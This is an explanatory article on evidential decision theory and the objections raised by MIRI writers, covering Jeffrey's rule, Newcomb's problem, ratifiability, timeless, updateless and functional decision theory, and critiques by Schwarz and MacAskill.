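# The case against evidential decision theory in timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

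## What is evidential decision theory, and why did MIRI's writers argue against it?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks the act with the highest expected value conditional on her picking it. Loosely, she picks the act she would be gladdest to learn she had picked. The theory descends from *The Logic of Decision* (1965, second edition 1983) by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), the agent picks the act whose effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Philosophers have argued over the two for half a century, largely through a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

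From 2009, a small group of writers rejected both theories and proposed replacements. They wrote at the discussion site LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They thought EDT gave the right answer to Newcomb's problem but the wrong answer to several others. How well their objections work depends partly on which version of EDT one means, because Jeffrey changed his mind about the theory at least twice.

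### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey wanted a theory of decision that made no use of causal notions. He treated everything an agent might do, and everything she might care about, as a proposition: "I study tonight", "I pass the exam", "it rains tomorrow". The agent has a probability for each proposition and also a value for each, which Jeffrey called its desirability. One rule ties them together:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S)

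Here S ranges over a set of states, exactly one of which is actual, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that A is true. The agent values A by considering how good A would be in each state, weighted by the probability of that state given A.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses an example to show why the weights need to be conditional. A student notices that she would have more fun not studying, whether or not she passes her exam. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2, so not studying looks better in either state. But she thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has one of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. The conditional probabilities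 account for the benefit of studying without any mention of causes.

V(A) measures how good it would be to learn that A is true, so philosophers call it news value. It also applies to things other than acts. In *Decision*, a draft chapter on his Princeton website, Jeffrey remarks that one can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that one cannot affect the weather. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. Its news value depends on everything the act is evidence for, including things the act does not cause.

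Causal theorists object to that last feature, and they change the weights to remove it. In David Lewis's version, which Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets beside Jeffrey's, the formula becomes:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × V(A and S)

In causal decision theory, the states are hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on what the agent does, such as "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't", and their probabilities are the same whichever act she is considering. Both theories give the student the same advice, because the whole correlation between studying and passing comes from the effect of studying. They differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

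### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and otherwise left it empty.

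| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If value goes by dollars, Jeffrey's rule gives:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an evidentialist takes one box. A causal theorist takes both, reasoning that the contents are already in place. If p is the chance that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is.

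Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. As Jeffrey points out in *Decision*, taking one box has the higher expected value as soon as it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. A predictor who was right 50.1% of the time about either choice would be accurate enough.

One-boxers point to the results, since nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million. Two-boxers argue that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would want the agent to take both boxes whatever it held, so the agent already knows what a better-informed adviser would say. They add that the people who left with $1,000 could not have got the million whichever choice they made. MIRI's writers side with the one-boxers on this problem and reject EDT for other reasons.

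### A rule that an agent would keep

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and wrote many of LessWrong's early essays. Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director when he and Yudkowsky published their joint paper on decision theory. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, worked out updateless decision theory in discussions on LessWrong. Yudkowsky introduced his own theory in the 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which opens with a question from Dai. In it, he credits Dai and Vladimir Nesov with perhaps solving a problem he had left open.

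In that post Yudkowsky described reflective consistency as a strong requirement on a self-modifying AI. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. A human in that position may only feel regret, but a program with access to its own source code can change its algorithm. Anyone who cares how the program will later behave therefore has reason to start it with an algorithm it would not choose to replace.

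CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent who follows CDT learns of the game before the predictor examines her. Rewriting herself to take only one box would cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. She would get only $1,000 if she left herself unchanged, so she should rewrite herself by CDT's own standard.

Yudkowsky limits the test to problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, or is disposed to decide, and never on how she reaches the decision. To show why, he imagines a superintelligence that will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order. Any sensible agent would rewrite herself to choose alphabetically, but that wouldn't show that her old way of deciding was flawed. Newcomb's problem falls within the limit because, by his account, the predictor responds only to the choice.

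An evidential agent gets Newcomb's problem right by taking one box, so Yudkowsky devised another case, Newcomb's Soda, to show where she fails. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. The chocolate soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda an unconscious desire for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will get $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will get $1,000. In past trials, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. The evidential agent therefore values chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. But if she could commit to a flavor before drinking, her choice would be no evidence about which soda she will get. Her chance of the million would be one half either way, so she would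 choose vanilla, worth $501,000, over chocolate, worth $500,000.

So she would commit herself to vanilla beforehand but choose chocolate in the moment, although eating vanilla pays the same whenever she decides on it. An evidentialist can object that the two decisions provide different evidence. Yudkowsky replies that a causal theorist could make a matching excuse in Newcomb's problem, where the early decision has different effects from the late one, and he rejects both excuses. This treats the two theories alike, but it judges consistency by whether the outcomes are the same, a standard an evidentialist has not accepted. The 90% record also may not apply to someone who chooses chocolate because of a calculation. The same doubt applies equally to the older smoking lesion case, on which MIRI's writers rely more heavily.

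Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) kept the same demand in *Functional Decision Theory*, saying that they would expect the correct theory "to endorse its own use".

### The formula they attacked

Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT like this:

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

P stands for the agent's beliefs, OBS for what she has observed, ACT for what she does and V for the utility of the outcome. "Argmax over a" picks out the act for which the expected value E is greatest. A machine could be programmed to follow the formula by starting from P, conditioning on the observation x, supposing each available act in turn, calculating its expected utility, and performing the best one. MIRI's writers use "hypothetical" to mean the picture of the world that the agent builds to evaluate an act. In EDT she builds it by conditioning on the act, which keeps every correlation she believes in.

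MIRI's writers generally object that conditioning on an action is the wrong way to construct a counterfactual. Suppose an agent is choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Conditional on her taking the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she actually took the $1, she would just be poorer. The example shows that conditioning on an action differs from supposing it counterfactually. It is weaker as an objection to EDT, because an agent who can see that there is no such stranger has already conditioned on that.

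In Newcomb's problem, where the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, the formula gives the same numbers as Jeffrey's. (The 2017 paper at one point prints $999,000 for taking one box, a slip for the $990,000 that appears a few pages later.) One difference is that the formula assumes the agent becomes certain of whatever it observes. This does no harm in simple puzzles, but Jeffrey denied that learning always works that way. In *Decision*, he describes how he and his wife came across the mayor of New York on Broadway and became sure who he was, though there was no proposition about their sensations that they could have conditioned on.

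More importantly, Jeffrey offered a way of checking whether an agent's preferences and probabilities are consistent, not a procedure. He described his theory as "bare logic, a framework for tracking your changing judgments". It doesn't specify where the probabilities come from, including the agent's probabilities for her own acts. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify this either, and they admit that it matters a great deal. Their formula ignores any act with probability zero, so an evidential agent who is certain she will take both boxes has no alternative to compare and takes both. They consider this dependence on prior beliefs a fault in EDT, but Jeffrey's second edition had in effect made use of it.

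### Ratifiability

Skyrms (1990) recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Newcomb's problem persuaded Jeffrey that the best choice does not always have the highest desirability. In the 1983 edition, Jeffrey added the requirement that an option be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best supposing one has decided on it. He had explained the idea in a 1981 paper, which Khan quotes: "it is my credences and desirabilities at the end of deliberation" that count, not the ones the agent began with.

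Skyrms makes the requirement exact. Take states that the agent cannot influence. Act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S) ≥ Σ P(S | A) × V(B and S)

Both sides use the probabilities that go with choosing A. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent has decided to take one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and switching to both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both boxes, the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and switching to one is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Since it is the only ratifiable choice, the amended theory recommends it, as causal decision theory does.

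One problem with the amendment is that it compares A with B using the probabilities that go with A, which is very close to what a causal theorist does. Skyrms notes that picking out states beyond the agent's influence takes causal judgment. Another problem is that sometimes no act is ratifiable. In Skyrms's example of a "mean demon", a predictor makes the agent lose 50 if he correctly predicts that she will choose the first act, 100 if he correctly predicts the second, and nothing if he predicts wrongly. Whichever act she settles on, she would do better to switch. Jeffrey later conceded that the criterion failed in certain cases.

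This explains why the MIRI papers cite Jeffrey's 1983 edition for opposite choices in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky repeats a remark from Marion Ledwig's 2000 dissertation on the problem, that the evidential theory of "Jeffrey [1983]" is the only formal decision theory Ledwig knows of that takes one box. A footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper cites the same edition for a version of EDT that takes both boxes and also smokes in the smoking lesion. The footnote is right about the theory Jeffrey recommended in 1983, but Ledwig's remark fits only his original 1965 rule. Another footnote in the 2017 paper describes ratification as a way of constructing the agent's beliefs so that her probability of taking one box goes to zero, after which even the simple formula has her take both.

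### Jeffrey's last view

Jeffrey later gave up ratifiability too. *Decision* closely resembles a chapter of his last book, *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing*, which he finished the day before he died in November 2002, according to the obituary *Remembering Dick Jeffrey*. In the draft he calls Newcomb problems "ill posed as decision problems", and in a note he acknowledges that elsewhere he had accepted them as decision problems and two-boxing as the correct solution.

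His first ground is that the usual story gives away too much. Let A be taking both boxes and B the opaque box's being empty. If the agent knows how likely B is given each act, and also how likely A is given B, then the odds on her own act follow:

P(A) / P(not A) = P(A | B) × P(B | not A) / [P(not A | B) × P(B | A)]

Suppose 99% of two-boxers and 1% of one-boxers find the box empty, and 99% of empty boxes go to two-boxers. An agent who accepts all three figures must think she is exactly 50% likely to take both boxes, so she can't decide without giving up one of the figures.

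Jeffrey's other argument is about deliberation. When an agent treats her act as influencing some state, the probability of the state given the act stays constant as she becomes more or less likely to perform the act. Jeffrey took that constancy as the mark of a genuine decision, and he thought Newcomb's problem lacked it, because some hidden condition influences both the choice and the prediction. He illustrates this with an urn of tickets marked "1" and "2" in unknown proportion, from which the agent and the predictor draw independently. At first, if the agent draws a "1", the predictor is two-thirds likely to have drawn one too, and taking one box looks far better. As she becomes surer of the mix, her own draw becomes weaker evidence about the predictor's. Eventually the difference it makes to the probability of the predictor's draw falls below 0.001, and she prefers both boxes. Jeffrey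 whimsically supposes that this takes a minute's thought. In his view, she is then finding out what she is already disposed to do rather than deciding.

The argument about fixed odds does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, because they specify how accurate the predictor is given each act but not how probable each act is. The argument about constancy does apply, but its force depends on how the predictor works. If she relies on a rough guess at the agent's character, further thought may well weaken the link between choice and prediction, as it does in the urn case. If she follows the agent's reasoning to its end, her accuracy can stay at 99% however long the agent thinks.

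In his late view, Jeffrey also returned to his original rule for genuine decisions, where he thought desirability was an adequate guide. MIRI's writers therefore attack a formula that is recognisably his, but they apply it without ratifiability to cases that he first amended it to handle and later refused to count as decisions. The result matches the theory in his 1965 book, but calling it "Jeffrey's theory" is misleading about his later views. Other philosophers have held it, including Arif Ahmed, who defended one-boxing on evidential grounds in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

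## What do timeless, updateless and functional decision theory put in its place?

An evidential agent updates her beliefs on what she has observed, then conditions them on each available act. MIRI's writers changed both steps. In timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent supposes an output for the computation she is running instead of an act. Updateless decision theory (UDT) shares that idea and also has her choose without updating first. Functional decision theory (FDT) puts both changes into a formula modelled on causal decision theory's. An evidentialist could accept either change without the other.

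### Timeless decision theory

Imagine two pocket calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to multiply 678 by 987. You know the full physical state of each and that both work, but you haven't done the multiplication. You know only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think these equally likely. The chance that both screens will show 669,186 is one half, because the calculators will agree. An ordinary causal diagram gives ½ × ½ = ¼, because once you know the physical state of each machine, nothing else in the diagram connects the two screens, so the screens are independent in the diagram.

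Yudkowsky repairs the diagram by adding a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents the agent's uncertainty about arithmetic, not a physical cause, and this uncertainty follows the same rules of inference as her uncertainty about causes.

He then treats the agent's own decision in the same way. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem copies an agent called Andy at 7 a.m. and runs the copy to see what it chooses, and the real Andy chooses at 8 a.m. Andy and the copy carry out the same computation, so they give the same answer, as the calculators do. One node in the diagram stands for the output of that computation. It has arrows to Andy's choice and to the copy's choice, and the copy's choice determines what goes into the opaque box. If Andy is a timeless agent, he works out how good the world would be for each value the node might take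 and returns the value with the best outcome, so he takes one box.

An evidential agent also takes one box, but she conditions on her act and so counts everything the act is evidence for, including any hidden condition that inclined her towards it. The timeless agent counts only what lies downstream of the computation. Yudkowsky uses evidential-sounding language when he describes this agent as evaluating expected utility "conditional upon" the output, but conditioning on the output has the same effect as setting it from outside, because no arrows lead into the output's node.

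A fixed computation can have only one output, so all but one of the worlds that a timeless agent considers are logically impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says the agent doesn't yet know which worlds are impossible. By contrast, a causal agent who pictures Andy taking one box while his copy takes two can see at once that the picture is inconsistent. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky postponed giving a full algorithm because he wanted to add further steps related to Jeffrey's ratifiability.

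### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares did give a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's beliefs, x her observations and V the utility of the outcome, as in the formula for EDT. G is a graph of what depends on what, including how physical events depend on the outputs of mathematical functions. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to some value, recalculates whatever lies downstream of it in the graph, and leaves everything else alone. A causal agent applies it to her physical act, while an FDT agent applies it to the output of the function she is using to decide. The function appears on both sides of the equation, which is harmless because the one on the right is a variable in her model, and she doesn't need to know its value in advance.

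Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that G must capture subjunctive dependence, and they also explain it with calculators. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, even if humans built one and aliens who independently discovered arithmetic built the other on the far side of the universe. Both screens depend on the same function, though neither affects the other. By contrast, if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the Parisian owner had bought a green one. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

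When an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, she keeps correlations like the one between the two calculators' answers but drops those like the one between their colours. An evidential agent keeps both. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's model of her are related in the same way as the two calculators. If she supposes that her function outputs "one box", the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so she calculates the same expected payoffs as an evidential agent does, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

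Some people object that an FDT agent who is nearly sure she will take one box should also be nearly sure that it contains the million, and so should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she could take both only if her decision function had a different output, in which case the predictor would probably have left out the million.

### Choosing without updating

In the FDT formula, the agent uses her observation x only to identify which output she is choosing, namely the one her function gives when the input is x. She does not condition on x. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it there, would leave the $1,000 behind.

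An evidential agent who sees the million compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. Since the predictor can foresee this, such agents nearly always find the second box empty. An FDT agent asks what would happen if her function returned "one box" when she saw the million, assuming that she would take both boxes if she saw none:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
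- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she leaves the $1,000 behind, although she can see the million in front of her.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue her only if she will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. An evidential agent gains nothing by paying once she is in the city, so she won't pay. If she can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. Many people think one should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, though the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold before meeting the transparent boxes, because seeing the money will cost her. They find it alarming that she can expect to lose by learning more.

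Wei Dai had dropped updating eight years earlier. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has source code S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Since the algorithm may not know which program the world is, it considers a list of candidates, and it proceeds as follows:

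1. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the ways the world-programs might run if S returned Y on input X.
2. It calculates the expected utility of Y, Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), where each E is a complete history of how all the programs run.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

It never rules out worlds inconsistent with X. It can safely ignore a program that never runs S on X and doesn't otherwise depend on the output, but only because the choice makes no difference to what that program does.

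The algorithm still uses evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the algorithm must state the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores points for accuracy. The outputs with the best average score over all possible orders of draws are the ones an ordinary Bayesian would give, such as 4/9 after one red ball. Updating and not updating lead to the same behaviour here because the algorithm's output after one sequence of draws doesn't affect its score after another.

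They come apart in counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 after heads. With a perfect predictor, she ends up with:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 if asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
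| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An evidential agent who sees the coin land heads compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. Dai's algorithm still gives heads and tails equal weight after observing heads, so it pays the $100 even though heads rules out receiving the $10,000. Dai does not specify how accurate the predictor is. If value is proportional to dollars, paying is better as long as it raises the chance of the favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

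Dai's post proposes a decision theory and never mentions EDT. It leaves a large part of the theory unfinished. Dai relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to form P_Y and says that how to handle uncertainty about mathematics is an open problem.

### An evidential theory that does not update

The theories therefore disagree about two questions: how to build hypotheticals, and whether to update before building them.

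| | Conditions on an option | Intervenes on an option |
|---|---|---|
| Updates first | EDT | CDT |
| Does not update first | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT, FDT |

FDT differs from updateless CDT in that the agent intervenes on the output of a function rather than on a physical event. UDT belongs in the bottom row, but Dai's post does not make clear which column. P_Y could equally be read as the result of intervening on the algorithm's output or as the conditional probability that the world-programs run a certain way, given that S returns Y on input X.

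Yudkowsky and Soares allow for the second reading in a footnote. They say that some functional decision theorists hope to define the theory by conditioning on the statement that the decision function has a certain output, and they call this "an evidential version of FDT". They didn't adopt this version because of a technical problem. The statement is false for every output except the actual one, and they had no definition of probability conditional on a false statement of logic.

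Updateless EDT is easier to define when logic raises no such difficulty. The agent considers policies, each of which says what she will do for every observation she might make, and uses the beliefs she had before observing anything:

Updateless EDT(P) = argmax over π of E(V | POLICY = π)

This formula gives the policy of paying $100 after heads in counterfactual mugging an expected value of $5,050, so the agent pays. She also leaves the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist troubled by these cases can therefore stop updating without giving up conditioning.

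MIRI's writers have tended to look for an updateless theory with causal hypotheticals, but not all of them think the case for one is complete. In one online exchange, a researcher sympathetic to the programme wrote that nobody had adequately established that updateless CDT was better than updateless EDT, and another participant agreed. One commenter suggested that the two theories might coincide for an agent who can observe her own internal state just before she calculates her decision. If the only arrow into her decision in the causal graph comes from that state, cutting it changes nothing once she knows the state. Someone replied that this was plausible but not obvious, because nobody has a good idea of what causal graphs with uncertainty about logic look like. The first researcher proposed a case to distinguish the theories, but it involves agents who don't know their own preferences.

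### Judging the theories by results

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it do better on average. They restrict the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. Yudkowsky had put much the same condition on his test of reflective consistency. They also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. When they wrote, they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

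Yudkowsky notes that the condition excludes Newcomb's problem as Nozick first described it, because Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone he expects to decide by tossing a coin. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they can't state the condition exactly. Suppose someone makes a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoff depends only on the act, yet the FDT agent always loses and a causal or evidential agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fair comparison is between the FDT agent and a causal agent who faces a copy of himself, but they have no general way to turn one problem into the other.

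Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He argues that the standard of fairness assumes what it should prove, because the results vary with what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidentialists will call that the right test. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the box. Schwarz grants that FDT wins many fair problems on one reading, but he thinks that reading is tailored to the theory.

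Schwarz also asks which agents to compare. Suppose a very reliable predictor blackmails only people she expects to pay, and she demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. FDT can recommend refusing, since people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz replies that someone who has received one can no longer choose not to be blackmailed and does far better by paying. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the demand is $1,000 and the secret would cost $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of those who refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends it even to someone who has already received the blackmail letter. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about whether to average over everyone who might have received the letter or only over those who did.

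In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children, while an agent who follows causal decision theory in his position has none and is happier. A reader objected that the father can't have faced the same choice if the son's existence is a reason to have children only for the son. Schwarz answered that the son needs only a reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.

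*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) makes the same complaint with a more extreme example, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to her choice.

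Both EDT and CDT advise paying the $100. FDT advises taking the bomb, because an agent whose decision function returns "left" will almost certainly find no bomb there. Under the agent's initial beliefs, this policy saves $100 nearly every time and kills her once in 10²⁴ times, so it has the higher expected value unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks no theory should recommend an option that the agent knows for certain to be worse.

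He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several meanings of getting the most utility, including how an agent does over her lifetime and how she would do if she met the same problem repeatedly. Most of these meanings concern which procedure it would be best to have, whereas EDT and CDT are theories of which act is right. The best procedure also depends on the world one lives in, since any other theory would be better in a world that burned functional decision theorists at the stake. MacAskill suggests that a causal theorist can say the best kind of person cooperates or keeps promises and still hold that a particular act of cooperation is irrational.

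Abram Demski, who worked on decision theory at MIRI, proposed a more exact standard in reply to MacAskill's post. He would judge an agent by the expected value of her policy before she observes anything, calculated from the beliefs that define the problem. Taking the left box is optimal by that standard. Demski compares objecting to it after seeing the bomb to calling a good bet irrational because it lost.

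MacAskill had already objected to this standard with an example about choosing a sandwich. Someone expects to prefer avocado to hummus, but tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. Judged by her earlier beliefs, avocado is still the better choice. Demski answered that her earlier beliefs should be used to judge her policy, not her choice of sandwich. Even by those beliefs, choosing whichever sandwich she prefers after tasting both is a better policy than choosing avocado regardless.

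Demski's standard is clear, and it removes the vagueness about fairness in problems with a single agent and stated probabilities. It won't persuade someone who thinks a rational agent should act on all the evidence she now has, because it assumes that she should not. It also gives little reason to prefer intervening to conditioning, because an agent who follows updateless EDT evaluates policies by the same starting beliefs and would also take the left box.

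### How to find subjunctive dependences

FDT needs the graph G as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a general method for inferring subjunctive dependences from observation and experiment, like the one Pearl developed for causes, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They consider it a technical difficulty, pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them.

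Schwarz doubts that the comparison with mathematicians helps. When mathematicians suppose something false, they will derive anything that follows from it, including contradictions. An FDT agent who reasoned this way could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the opaque box empty, and also that it would leave the box full. He suggests that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is false but possible.

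MacAskill argues that without a method, FDT's advice is unclear even in Newcomb's problem. A predictor might rely only on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. The predictor isn't running anything like the agent's decision function, so FDT would seem to treat the correlation as a coincidence and recommend taking both boxes. An evidential agent doesn't need to know how the predictor works, as long as the correlation still holds given everything the agent knows about herself. Demski accepts that FDT might recommend taking both boxes with such a crude predictor, and isn't sure that this is a mistake.

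MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same function. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and none where an ordinary one shows a minus. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive" and different functions if it means "negative", but nothing in the machinery determines what the sign means.

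Writers on LessWrong were still arguing over FDT in the summer of 2026. In his 2019 comments, Demski had called the difficulty serious enough to be damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he thought that CDT and EDT would face it too once an agent could prove things about her own choices. He pointed to some progress with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or refuted. By then it had produced only a way of conditioning on such statements. He described this as closer in spirit to EDT, and it matched FDT's advice in some problems but not in general.

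## Does the smoking lesion show that evidential decision theory gives bad advice?

The smoking lesion is the best-known objection to EDT. It is set in a world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of people with the lesion develop fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. An agent can't observe whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000, with dollars standing for utility.

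Suppose she takes smoking as sure evidence that she has the lesion, and refraining as sure evidence that she doesn't. Jeffrey's rule then gives:

- Smoke: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000
- Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

So the evidential agent refrains. She would do the same even if smoking were much weaker evidence of the lesion. The lesion lowers her chance of survival by 98 percentage points, so refraining is better news as long as smoking raises the probability of the lesion by more than about 0.001.

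But refraining would not improve her health. Smoking doesn't change the probability that she has the lesion, whatever it is, and it adds $1,000, so a causal agent smokes. Most people who consider the case agree that she should smoke.

The figures match those in Newcomb's problem because the two cases have the same probabilities under different labels. The lesion corresponds to a disposition to take both boxes, cancer to the prediction, and survival to the full box. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must therefore either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. MIRI's writers want an agent who takes one box and smokes. Causal theorists say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares think this may fairly explain EDT's success there, since EDT does badly in the smoking lesion case, but they think it begs the question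 against a theory that gets both cases right.

### Why a lesion is not a predictor

FDT can distinguish the cases because the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function and the cancer doesn't. The predictor has a model of that function, so if the function had a different output, a good predictor would probably have made a different prediction. The lesion contains no such model, so the agent would still have been born with the same arteries.

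A formal model of this problem has to make the agent uncertain about her own preferences, because the lesion works by making her like smoking and she can't tell whether she has it. Yudkowsky and Soares give her one of two utility functions. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. She calculates with the function she has, but doesn't know which one it is.

Suppose she is in fact a smoke-lover and assigns probability p to having the lesion. She compares what would happen if the decision function that goes with smoke-loving preferences returned "smoke" and if it returned "refrain". The probability of cancer is the same either way, and the function controls her act only if she has the lesion. Returning "smoke" is therefore better by p × $1,000 in expectation, so she smokes.

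### Chewing gum and Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky had used a different example in 2010, because readers know that smoking really does cause cancer. In his version, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of those who don't. A second study then finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
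|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum protects people with and without the gene, but a friend would be alarmed to hear that you had decided to chew it. (The two studies can't both be right about the same people, because no mixture of 89% and 8% averages 90%, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Yudkowsky calls such cases Solomon's problem, after an example in which King Solomon considers sending for another man's wife. Sending for her would be a sign that he lacks charisma and will face a revolt, but it would not cause the revolt.

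In 1969 Nozick challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like these. Yudkowsky answers that, before the predictor examines her, a causal agent would gladly commit to taking one box, but she would see no reason to commit to avoiding gum. So the cases differ in which commitments are worth making, even by the standards of causal decision theory.

Newcomb's Soda applies the same test to EDT. In that case, the chocolate soda earns $1,000,000, vanilla ice cream earns $1,000, and 90% of earlier subjects chose the ice cream that matched their randomly assigned soda. Yudkowsky argues from it to a charge of dynamic inconsistency:

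1. Before drinking the soda, the agent values vanilla at $501,000 and chocolate at $500,000, so she would pay to commit to vanilla.
2. If she is still free when she reaches the ice cream, she values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she chooses chocolate.
3. The payoff depends only on the soda and the ice cream, so anyone who eats vanilla does equally well whether she decided on it in advance or at the last moment.
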